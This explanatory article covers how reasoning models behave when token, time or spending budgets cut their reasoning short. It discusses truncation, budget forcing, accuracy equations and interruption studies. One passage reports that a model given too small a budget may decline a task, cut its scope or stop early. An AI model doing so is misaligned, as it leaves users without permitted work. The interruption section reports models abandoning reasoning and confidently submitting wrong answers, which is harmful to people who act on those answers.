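# Acting on unfinished AI reasoning when token or time budgets run out

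## What happens when a model reaches its token or time limit?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. It produces them one at a time, each depending on the text before it. Reasoning models, a type that OpenAI's o1 made prominent in 2024, write out a long working, called the reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual layout as a "thinking box", in which the model searches, backtracks and checks its work, followed by a tidy solution and then the answer. A special marker closes the box, and software outside the model can also insert that marker.

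Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. Using more of it often improves the answers, an effect that *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls test-time scaling, but it also takes more time and costs more money. OpenAI says the reasoning behind one response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it bills developers for all of them even though developers never see them. Most systems therefore set some kind of budget, and sometimes it runs out before the model has finished, which cuts off the output. This is called truncation. Truncation during the reasoning leaves a reasoning trace with no answer.

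### The limits a run can meet

The word "budget" refers to several different limits. Some apply to a single response, and others apply to an agent, which is a model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as web searches and reading the results. A harness is the software that runs the loop and enforces its limits.

| Limit | What it bounds | Who sets it | Does the model's input include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
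| Output cap | Reasoning and answer in one response | Developer, up to the provider's ceiling | Normally not |
| Thinking budget | Reasoning only | Developer, where the provider offers it | Normally not |
| Context window | All input and output together | Maker of the model | On a few models |
| Step limit | Rounds of an agent's loop | Developer of the harness | Only if the harness adds it |
| Deadline | Clock time | User or surrounding system | Only if someone adds it |
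| Spending cap | Money across a session | Whoever runs the agent | Only if the prompt states it |
| Task budget | Tokens across an agent's whole task | Developer | Yes, as a countdown |

The output cap covers the reasoning as well as the answer, which newcomers may not expect. A cap that would be generous for a 300-word reply can run out before the reply begins. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the two together when they first try its models.

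A separate thinking budget avoids this by limiting only the reasoning, but Google and Anthropic have moved away from it. According to Google Cloud, Gemini models up to version 2.5 accept a maximum number of thinking tokens, while Gemini 3 models take a level such as "high". Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that the budget was only a target on older Claude models, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the budget among the settings that now return an error. Developers who use these newer Claude models have the hard output cap and a soft "effort" setting.

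The context window is the total text a model can draw on at once, including its own output. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists windows of a million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for most older ones. Agents tend to fill the window with accumulated tool results, even when each response is short. A step limit is cruder, and one example from AG2, a framework for building agents, uses a line of code to cap the conversation at two turns.

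Unlike other limits, a deadline may not be known in advance. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) studies cutoffs that come from a user or the environment, often unpredictably. Spending caps can be slightly exceeded. The cap that *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates for Anthropic's hosted agents takes effect only between requests to the model, so the request that exceeds the cap still finishes.

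The model never sees most of these figures, so it can't pace itself against them. Among Claude models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of their remaining context window. The task budget is meant to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that the provider inserts into the model's input so that the model can wrap up and report its progress in time. The countdown is advisory and the model may overrun it, so the output cap is still the enforced limit. Telling a model its limit also changes how it works long before it reaches that limit. An earlier version of *Task budgets* warned that a model with far too small a budget may decline the task, reduce its scope or stop early.

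### What the system can do at the limit

The simplest option is to return whatever the model has produced so far. OpenAI's models return a response with the status "incomplete", which may contain no visible text but is still billed. In a forum thread titled *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, a Gemini 2.5 Pro user posted the record of a call that used 65,535 tokens on thinking and none on an answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), an evaluation of models on legal documents, reports seventeen responses from Qwen models that hit a limit of 32,768 tokens with a reasoning trace and no final answer. The set-up had not reserved any tokens for the answer. If the model reaches the limit while writing its answer, the text stops mid-sentence or the program is missing its last lines.

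The system can instead end the model's reasoning and make it answer from what it has so far, which produces a forced answer. This procedure has several variants, which are described below.

The work can also continue in a new call. Anthropic's *Umgang mit Stop-Gründen*, a guide to the reasons a response can end, suggests in its sample code making another request when the output cap has cut a reply short. OpenAI lets a later call reuse reasoning from earlier turns if the model belongs to the same family. Continuing effectively raises the budget, and the cost can grow quickly. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent given ten cents to write a market survey stopped at twelve cents, after eleven tool calls, without having written any messages. Its files and conversation stayed intact, and once Avilla raised the cap to five dollars, it resumed where it had left off and finished at $1.83, about eighteen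 times the original allowance.

When the context window is full, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the system replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary and the model continues from that. Raising the budget doesn't help, because it doesn't make the window any larger. Anything the summary omits is no longer in the model's input, including reasoning that seemed unimportant at the time. If a developer's own code rewrites the history, Anthropic's server also no longer has a record of how many tokens the agent has used, so the countdown restarts from the full budget unless the developer passes along the remaining amount.

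### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the term "budget forcing" for controlling the length of a model's reasoning from outside the model. The harness shortens the reasoning by appending the end-of-thinking marker, optionally with the words "Final Answer:". It prolongs the reasoning by suppressing that marker when the model would otherwise produce it and appending "Wait" instead.

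Qwen's *Quickstart*, the manual for Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 models, sets out the shortening version as two rounds of generation:

1. The harness lets the model generate up to the thinking budget and stops it there.
2. It searches the output for two markers. If the end-of-turn marker is present, the model has already finished and the harness leaves the answer alone. If only the end-of-thinking marker is present, the reasoning is complete and the answer just needs room to continue.
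3. If neither is present, the harness adds a sentence to the trace. It begins "Considering the limited time by the user" and goes on, in the model's own voice, to say that the solution has to come now. The end-of-thinking marker follows.
4. The harness feeds the question, the unfinished trace and the added sentence back in, and the model generates again, this time writing the answer.

The inserted text is 24 tokens long. The manual's demonstration sets a budget of only 16 tokens, so the reasoning stops just after the model restates the request for a short introduction to language models. The answer is still fine because the request needed little reasoning. For real use, Qwen recommends a budget above 1,024 tokens.

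Wu and colleagues write the same two rounds formally. Let M be the model, q the question, X the fraction of the full trace that exists at the cut, rₓ the trace up to that point and i the inserted text. Then

M(q) → rₓ

M(q, rₓ, i) → (r′, a′)

where r′ is any further reasoning and a′ the answer. A hard stop makes r′ empty. The quantity of interest is the probability that a′ is correct given X and i, which makes plain that accuracy can depend on the wording of the insertion as well as on the moment of the cut. If i is only the end-of-thinking marker, the model can still slip some working into its answer. If i also opens the answer, with the start of a formula box in mathematics or of a code block in programming, the model has to begin the answer at once. Ma and colleagues use "Final Answer:" in this role, and add the end-of-thinking marker only when the model is still inside the thinking box.

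Software can also force the reasoning to end within a single generation pass. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025), the software adjusts next-token probabilities while the model writes. Near 95% of the budget, it makes the marker that closes the reasoning more likely, so the model can stop at a natural break. At the limit, it inserts the marker itself.

A different model can also supply the answer. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of seven current reasoning models at 1,500 tokens on five multiple-choice benchmarks. Runs that had finished by then kept their own answers. For the others, the researchers either forced an answer from the original model or gave roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning to Jev, a cheap model that picks among fixed options without writing any text. Overall accuracy was 71.7%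 with forcing and 75.8% with Jev, compared with 76.9% for uncut runs. Some of Jev's lead probably comes from its own knowledge, since it scored 68.0% from the questions alone.

All of these methods except the last require the developer to write part of the model's output. Anthropic doesn't allow this on Claude Fable 5.2, which returns an error if a request supplies the start of the model's reply, so outside developers cannot budget-force the model in this way. Experiments on forcing therefore rely heavily on open models.

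### One problem cut at three points

The following example is invented for illustration. A school is taking 130 pupils on a trip. Each bus holds 40 and costs $300. What does the school pay for buses? Left to finish, a model might reason like this:

> 130 divided by 40 is 3.25. So the school needs 3 buses, and 3 times $300 is $900. But 3 buses hold only 120 pupils, and 10 are left over. The school needs 4 buses, and 4 times $300 is $1,200.

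Suppose that the harness forces an answer at the limit and submits it only if it is an amount in dollars.

If the limit falls after the first sentence, the forced answer might be "3.25 buses". The harness rejects it, so the outcome is **no answer submitted**, also called a withheld answer. If the limit falls after the second sentence, the model answers "$900", which passes the check, so the outcome is **wrong answer submitted**. If it falls after the last sentence, the model answers "$1,200", and the outcome is **right answer submitted**.

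A harness with no forcing step would have submitted nothing in any of these cases, even the last, where the trace already contained the correct figure. Forcing gets that figure submitted, but it also lets the incorrect $900 through. The format check can't catch the $900 because it is as well formed as the $1,200.

### Who or what ends the reasoning

In the bus example, the reasoning stopped when the tokens ran out. When a limit ends the reasoning like this, we can't tell from the cutoff how the reasoning was going. The model may have been one sentence away from correcting a mistake, or it may have been repeating itself for pages.

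An early exit differs from reaching a limit because a rule ends the reasoning when there is some evidence that more is unnecessary. Wang and colleagues tested such rules by consulting Jev every 500 tokens and stopping, for example, once Jev's confidence in its choice was high and the choice had stopped changing. How well such a rule works depends on how reliable that evidence is.

A natural stop occurs when the model ends its own reasoning before reaching any limit. Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes models that decide for each request whether to reason and for how long. A natural stop doesn't guarantee that the work is done. When Muennighoff and colleagues had their model s1-32B count the letter r in "raspberry", it reached two and tried to stop. They suppressed the marker that ends its reasoning and appended "Wait", and the model recounted and found three. The same method raised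 its score on thirty competition problems from 50% to 57%.

The distinction between stopping by choice and being cut off is less clear when someone asks a model to hurry or gives it a countdown. The model still decides when to stop, but under outside pressure, and readers can't see that pressure in a log that records only a normal ending.

### Why acting on the answer matters more than producing it

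Inserting a couple of dozen tokens at the limit will get an answer out of most open models, however little reasoning is behind it. The consequences depend on how a person or program uses that answer. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and a blank the same score, zero, so a forced guess can only help the score, but few tasks outside benchmarks treat the two as equal.

An empty response can also do damage if the surrounding software doesn't detect it. In the forum post *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a developer describes calls that occasionally returned nothing and raised no error, so the application passed a broken response to its user. The developer suspected that reasoning had used up the token limit. Avilla's agent handles its cap better because it pauses, and a supervising program can receive a notice and decide whether to pay for more work or leave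 the task where it is.

A blank answer means someone at the school has to redo the sum. But if the office books buses based on the $900 figure, ten pupils will have no seat on the morning of the trip.

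## How much accuracy is lost when reasoning is cut off?

The loss depends mostly on how many runs hit the limit before they finish, so it varies widely with the model, task and budget. With a cap of 512 tokens, one small model scored 36 percentage points lower on school arithmetic than it did with reasoning switched off. Forcing answers after 1,500 tokens lowered the scores of seven newer models by an average of one point on medical exam questions and fifteen on graduate-level science.

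### The s1 curve and what produced it

Much of the interest in this question goes back to s1, the model with which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in January 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it for 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, using 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. They found that the model's accuracy rose with the length of its reasoning.

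The best-known part of that line is the rise from 50% to 57% mentioned earlier. The test was AIME 2024, an American school competition, and it had only thirty problems, so the rise amounts to two more correct answers. The score leveled off once the researchers had blocked the model's attempts to stop six times, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The inserted word may also matter, but the evidence is a difference of one problem. After two blocked stops, "Wait" brought the score to 53.3%, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left it at 50%.

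In *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Guojun Wu (2025) examined shortening and prolonging reasoning separately, using s1 and four other models on the same thirty problems. Shortening alone produced the rising curve in every model on which Wu could impose a cap, including two ordinary Qwen2.5 models not specially trained on long reasoning. A small cap forces premature answers to problems that need more tokens, which lowers the left end of the curve. The right end is the model's score without intervention. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while its best score also rose.

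The ordinary Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the token cap fell about 100 tokens short of what they needed, but s1 could still be right when only a third of its output was kept. This is because in long traces, the model often reaches the answer early and then checks it or solves the problem again. The comparison is imperfect because Wu had to use a separate instruction to get early answers from the models other than s1, and one of them kept reasoning anyway.

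Prolonging reasoning affected accuracy much less than cutting it off. Inserting "Wait" twice raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 28.3% to 30.0% and left that of a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs unchanged at 77.8%. Most answers stayed the same, and after the second "Wait" DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word in 87% of cases. The accuracy of s1 held roughly steady up to four insertions, then fluctuated as the model switched back and forth between answers to the same problem. In Wu's example, which asks whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, the answer went from wrong to right after one "Wait" and back to wrong after the next.

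Prolonging reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one case, it rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at an average of 15,980 tokens. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the same pattern, with output becoming repetitive as accuracy fell.

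Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a toy model, in which an answer is a point on a line. Let d be the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, s the spread of the model's answers, and r the width of the region that earns a reward. If both distributions are bell curves, then

expected reward = 1/√(2π(s² + r²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + r²)))

When the average answer is far from the correct one, more spread helps at first because some answers land near the correct one. Once s² + r² exceeds d², more spread makes those answers rarer. The researchers found that their smallest model's answers became more varied as they kept adding "Wait", which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. They call the early gains an illusion, although users still get more correct answers at that stage.

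### Accuracy as a sum over finished and cut runs

To estimate what a limit costs, we need to know how many runs it cuts and how often those runs are right. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, set this out as an equation. Let L be the length a trace would reach with no limit, and b the budget. Every run either finishes (L ≤ b) or doesn't (L > b), so by the law of total probability

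P(correct) = P(L ≤ b) × P(correct | L ≤ b) + P(L > b) × P(correct | L > b)

Write F for the share of runs that finish within the budget, A₁ for accuracy when finished and A₀ for accuracy when cut. Then

accuracy = F × A₁ + (1 − F) × A₀

This holds for any model and any task, and a small sample is enough to estimate the terms. In twenty trials, the researchers drew 50 questions at random and used them to predict accuracy at several budgets, with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

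Their main case is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. One cap covered both the reasoning and the answer. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the runs that the cap cut, 31.8% were right. So

0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%

With reasoning switched off, the same model under the same cap scored 93.1% and used 152 tokens on average, compared with 460 with reasoning on. At a cap of 256 tokens, the accuracy gap was wider, 87.5% without reasoning against 18.0% with it, because 98.6% of the reasoning runs hit the cap. Ma and colleagues had already found in 2025 that a model can do better without its thinking section when tokens are limited. The equation adds a way to predict when this will happen.

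The 31.8% calls for some caution because these runs had no separate forcing step. When a response contained no marked answer, the scoring software took the last number in the text. For the school bus problem, cut after the second sentence, it would have returned 900. Without this fallback, the overall score at 512 tokens falls below 6%. More than a third of the runs had finished, so requiring a marked answer must have rejected most of the finished answers too, and the low score reflects missing answer marks as well as truncation. A₀ therefore depends partly on the software that reads the output.

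### The crossover budget

Reasoning usually pays off if the budget is large enough. The crossover budget is the point at which accuracy with reasoning on catches up with accuracy with reasoning off. Call the latter N. Setting the two equal and solving for F gives the share of traces that must finish:

F = (N − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, the share of traces that must finish before reasoning is worth turning on is (93.1 − 31.8) / (99.0 − 31.8), or about 0.91. All three accuracies change with the budget, so this is only a rough target, but 37% is far below it. The required share is higher for models that do better without reasoning. For the 27-billion-parameter model in the study, it is about 97%.

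On the easy questions in GSM8K, Qwen3-8B with reasoning matched its score without reasoning once the cap reached 2,048 tokens, but it used 744 tokens on average instead of 153. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems, reasoning became more accurate than answering without it at a cap between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. For five non-mathematical reasoning tasks taken together, this crossover fell between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, but the individual tasks ranged from about 512 for evaluating true-or-false expressions to more than 2,048 for judging causes. A developer would have to measure the crossover for each model and task.

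### Do larger models lose more?

Nie and colleagues report that the loss grows with model size. Their GSM8K results at a cap of 512 tokens look like this:

| Model | Questions | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,319 | 56.9% | 93.1% | 36.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,319 | 15.5% | 93.2% | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,319 | 18.4% | 95.5% | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 120 | 60.0% | 98.3% | 38.3 |

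In the table, the gap follows model generation, with no simple effect of size. The 9-billion-parameter model lost as much as one three times as large, and the largest model lost about as much as the smallest. Qwen3.5 models write longer traces, and only 0.7% of the 27-billion-parameter model's runs finished within 512 tokens. Even at 4,096 tokens, it scored 87.5% with reasoning and 98.0% without. These figures fit well with the equation's prediction that models with longer traces lose more.

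Trace length varies just as much among newer models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Wang and colleagues recorded a median of 852 reasoning tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6,089 for Qwen3.8 Flash, a much cheaper model. Within 1,500 tokens, 59% of the DeepSeek runs had finished with a valid answer, compared with 27% of the Qwen runs. The same cap therefore affects some models much more severely than others, and neither price nor size reliably predicts which.

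### Why a natural stop signals reliability

At 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B was about three times as likely to be right when it stopped by itself as when the cap cut it off. Nie and colleagues point out that this signal is free, since the harness only has to check whether the output ended before the cap. (They counted a run as finished if it used less than 95% of the budget.)

Part of the difference comes from how hard the questions are. Easy questions need short traces, so the runs that finish early are mostly on easy questions, which the model would have answered correctly anyway. It gets 93.1% of the whole set right with no reasoning. So we can't conclude that the cut runs would have reached 99% with a larger budget.

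Some evidence suggests that a naturally short trace is a good sign even when the question stays the same. Muennighoff and colleagues had s1 retry each AIME problem until a trace came in under a set length, and accuracy was higher with shorter limits. On one problem, the model went straight to the right approach at 4,000 tokens, but at 8,000 it backtracked repeatedly and got the answer wrong. The researchers suspect that long traces are often long because the model made an early mistake. The method is impractical, since a limit of 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts per problem, but the result suggests that a run which hits the limit is more likely to have already gone wrong.

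### Separate budgets for reasoning and answering

Nie and colleagues use the term "coupling tax" for the accuracy lost because the reasoning and the answer share one cap. Their remedy is to give each its own budget. The model reasons up to the first limit, and a second call, with reasoning switched off, reads the trace and writes the answer within the second limit. Finished runs are unaffected, so the gain comes entirely from the cut ones:

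gain = (1 − F) × (accuracy of the separate answer − A₀)

The researchers tested this on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. In their procedure, the model first answers each question without reasoning, and the answer is accepted if the model finishes within 512 tokens. This happened for 216 of the 500 questions. The other 284 went on to a reasoning stage, with either a shared budget or separate ones.

| Method | 2,048-token limit | 4,096-token limit |
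|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Reasoning on, shared budget | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Two stages, shared budget | 55.0% | 71.8% |
| Two stages, separate budgets | 67.2% | 74.0% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they differ only in how the model is allowed to answer. Separating the budgets raised accuracy by 12.2 points at the smaller limit and 2.2 at the larger one. The equation predicts that the gain will shrink as more traces finish, and the number finishing in the reasoning stage rose from 25 to 127. At 2,048 tokens, rescuing cut traces recovered most of the loss, but accuracy was still slightly lower than with reasoning turned off.

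The size of the answer budget also matters. When the researchers allowed 512 tokens for the answer and retried failed extractions, the score at the larger limit rose from 74.0% to 78.8%. A majority vote over five attempts without reasoning scored 76.6% with about the same number of output tokens. The reasoning procedure's second call also has to read the trace back in, and counting those input tokens raises the total from 2,645 to 3,931 tokens per question. The best result, 83.6%, came from using the vote when at least three of the five attempts agreed and the reasoning procedure otherwise.

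### A second model reads the unfinished trace

In the October 2026 experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues took the separate answer from Jev, the model that only picks among options. Their forced-answer results, which cover 35 model-benchmark pairs and a wide range of budgets, are also the most direct measurement of truncation loss in current models. Accuracy with forcing rose from 65.5% at 500 tokens to 75.0% at 4,000, and at 16,000 it was within 0.1 points of the uncut runs. The loss was large only at budgets that cut off many runs, as expected from the equation.

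Jev's overall lead of 4.1 points at 1,500 tokens widens to 8.6 on the questions that the limit actually cut. After a correction for testing so many pairs, Jev was significantly better in 17 of the 35 and significantly worse in none. The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Uncut run | Forced at 1,500 | Jev at 1,500 | Jev with no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 88.3% | 72.9% | 82.0% | 78.3% |
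| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 66.3% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 56.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 95.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 48.9% | 47.5% | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 86.1% | 84.3% | 87.4% | 84.5% |

The first row shows that on GPQA Diamond, Jev did better from the question alone than the reasoning models did when forced to answer at 1,500 tokens, so its lead there can't all come from skill at reading traces. The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as a reader. It scored much lower than Jev from the questions alone, at 54.2%. Given the same traces as Jev at 1,500 tokens, it reached 72.9%, only about a point above forcing the reasoning models to answer. That suggests a fresh reader helps modestly and the rest of Jev's lead is particular to Jev.

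Some of the gap may come from how the researchers forced the answers. For five of the models, they sent the unfinished trace in a new request with reasoning switched off, and Jev led by 2.9 points. For the other two, they closed the reasoning and started the answer directly, and Jev led by 7.2 points. The two groups contain different models, so the method may not be the cause. The amount of text each side read doesn't explain the gap. It stayed near eight points on cut questions when both saw only about the last 1,000 tokens.

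Jev needs a list of options to pick from, so it couldn't be used this way on open-ended tasks. Forced answers may also lose more accuracy on these tasks, since even a blind guess is sometimes right on a multiple-choice question. Answering with Jev at 1,500 tokens cost about a third as much as a full run, a saving relevant to the rules for stopping early.

### What this implies for frontier models

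*The Coupling Tax* tests models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, under caps far below what developers usually give a leading model, so its 36-point gap on GSM8K can't be used to predict the gap for Claude or GPT. Wang and colleagues used newer and in some cases much stronger models, but only ones whose reasoning text is visible. No comparable published experiment has cut off the hidden reasoning of a 2026 frontier model and forced it to answer.

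The closest evidence comes from the older Gemini 2.5 models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) raised their thinking budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and accuracy rose by more than six points on short factual questions and by more on questions that need several steps. The study attributes both gains to reasoning that was incomplete at the low budgets. Most other models in the study gained little from longer reasoning on such questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort with almost no change in accuracy.

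What researchers do publish for newer models is accuracy at different effort settings. Wang and colleagues give one such curve for GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, with the average number of output tokens at each setting:

| Effort | GPQA Diamond | Tokens | MedXpertQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 123 | 42.4% | 69 |
| Low | 85.1% | 559 | 53.4% | 331 |
| Medium | 88.1% | 1,207 | 53.2% | 593 |
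| High | 88.1% | 2,006 | 53.0% | 924 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the first few hundred tokens, but these are complete runs in which the model reasons briefly and then answers. There is no reason to expect 85.1% from a high-effort run cut off partway through at 559 tokens. Low effort looks like the better way to save tokens where it is available. Luna on low effort was cheaper than every combination of reasoning model and Jev at 1,500 tokens, and at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons, although these comparisons are between different models.

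In other tests, the benefit of more reasoning effort varies with the task. *GIM* (2026), a test that mixes several kinds of thinking, places models on a statistical scale of ability. Going from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.92 units and GPT-5.4 by 0.62, roughly the distance between two frontier models. On the simplest scale of this type, a gain of 0.92 units would raise a 50% chance of success to about 71%. Logic and arithmetic gained most from the last increase in effort, and general knowledge gained least. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1 Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% with about 2.5 times the tokens.

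On other tasks, accuracy barely rises with reasoning effort. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), where models pick the intended meaning of a word, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at low effort and 94.6% at its highest setting. On the organising tasks of *InfoOrgBench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort with no measurable gain. The effect can also differ between related models on the same questions. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests judgement in long projects, found that GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 43.8% to 54.5% on research questions as effort rose, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not improve. None of the 6,024 responses in that experiment hit the token limit, so none of its results reflect truncated reasoning.

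For the newest models, even scores at different effort settings can be hard to find. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a leading score of 65 on the company's index at the maximum setting, where the model wrote 275 million tokens, compared with a median of 72.8 million. That single result doesn't show how the model would score with half as many tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores changed over much longer runs in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, counting both input and output. They recorded the token count at which each attempt first reached its best score, which shows what a smaller budget would have missed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million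 added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points, though this result comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and HealthBench, a medical test.

In these figures, a model gets credit if any of its submissions was right, and it could submit up to 999 times. Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore comes from extra attempts. The gain shrank to 8.3 points when the model wasn't told whether its submissions were right. Still, the results show that even a million-token budget can limit a frontier model on hard enough tasks.

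The basic mechanism of the coupling tax also applies to frontier models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with a limit of 24,000 output tokens for reasoning and response together, and runs cut off before the final response left no readable answer. A₀ is then zero, so accuracy = F × A₁. Developers can estimate F and A₁ without seeing the reasoning by running a sample of their own questions with a generous cap and recording how many output tokens the provider bills for each. F is the share of runs that would have fit under a smaller cap, and A₁ is the share of those that were right.

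## How do models behave when they are interrupted or told to hurry?

After a hard stop cuts off their reasoning, open models often keep reasoning in the answer, while a request to hurry can make them abandon their reasoning almost at once. Instructions and settings chosen before the run starts can improve the answer at a tight limit, partly because more runs finish in time. Some agents have also hurried without being asked, apparently because they misjudged how much of their context window was left.

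### Three models cut at five points

Wu and colleagues tested three open models: Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high effort, and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2. They used 500 problems from GSM8K, all of MATH-500, the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They first let the model finish each problem, then replayed its trace and interrupted it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the full length. This method interrupts easy and hard problems at the same stage of the work. It can't show the effect of a cap of, say, 2,000 tokens, because a real system doesn't know in advance how long the trace will be.

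The interruptions took two forms. A hard stop ended the reasoning and required an answer. A request to speed up let the model keep reasoning, but added a passage to its trace, written in the model's own voice, about the user wanting an answer as soon as possible. In both cases, the system prompt had warned the model that the user might interrupt.

### After a hard stop, the reasoning moves into the answer

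Accuracy generally rose as the cut came later, and Wu and colleagues found that even cutting the reasoning off halfway lowered accuracy only slightly if they inserted just the end-of-thinking marker. That would make the models close to an anytime algorithm, a method that gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped and a better one if it runs longer.

However, when cut off early on AIME and LiveCodeBench, the models often continued their reasoning in the final answer, which made it up to ten times as long as an answer that followed a full trace. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. In the school bus example, a model cut off at "$900" might start its answer by checking the number of seats, notice the ten pupils left over and arrive at $1,200. The office would get the right figure, but the hard stop would have saved much less time than one would estimate from the log of reasoning tokens.

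To prevent leakage, the researchers also tried the stricter insertion described earlier, which begins the answer for the model. On mathematics, this shortened the responses and lowered accuracy, so some of the accuracy after a plain hard stop had come from the extra reasoning in the response. On programming tasks it made little difference, because the models reasoned in the comments of their code. In one example, a model had to identify which roads in a network would lengthen the shortest route if they closed. It wrote a standard route-finding program, then filled pages of comments with conditions it had tried and rejected, and wrote "I'm stuck" in one of them, before it completed the code.

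A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes reasoned after giving its answer. When the researchers forced it to answer a question about three people's ages, it put 12 in the answer box. It then wrote a step-by-step explanation that came to 24 and put that in a second box. The answer recorded for the model would depend on whether the software reads the first box or the last.

Leakage makes graphs of accuracy against thinking tokens misleading if they leave out the tokens in the answer, and it means a harness with a real deadline has to limit the answer as well as the reasoning. After a hard stop, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters were about equally accurate on the easier mathematics sets. The larger models were clearly more accurate only on AIME.

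### A request to hurry can end the reasoning almost at once

Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b generally wrote less after being asked to speed up, while Magistral's output length hardly changed. On GSM8K and MATH-500, users got faster answers with about the same accuracy. When the request came after 90% of the trace was written, models sometimes used more tokens than they would have needed to finish, because they also discussed the request.

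On AIME and LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell by up to 30%. In many of the failed runs, the model closed its reasoning within a few tokens of reading the request. Wu and colleagues call this panic, which they define only by behavior, as ending the reasoning after using less than 1% of the remaining context (fewer than 300 tokens if 30,000 remain). When the request came 30% of the way through, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. Elsewhere the paper attributes up to 80% of the lost performance to panic, so its share depends on the measure, but it is the main cause on both.

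In one published example, a lottery player picks four numbers out of ten, and the task is to find the probability that the player won the grand prize, given that they won some prize. When it was interrupted, gpt-oss-20b had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and that one of them wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After the request, the model wrote that it had everything it needed, set up the correct division in its answer, and gave the result as 1/105. It had finished nearly all of the mathematics, and a brief check would probably have caught the error in the last line.

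The same study changed the problem partway through the reasoning, for instance by correcting a number in the question. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of these errors, the model doubted the correction or carried on with the old version of the problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified the correction, fixed this on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only partly on the harder datasets.

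### Comparing runs at the same stopping point

In these experiments, the request to hurry came partway through the work. Developers more often ask for brevity at the start, either in the prompt or with an effort setting. These controls shorten reasoning, but the model may simply be stopping sooner without reasoning more efficiently. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tries to distinguish earlier stopping from more efficient reasoning.

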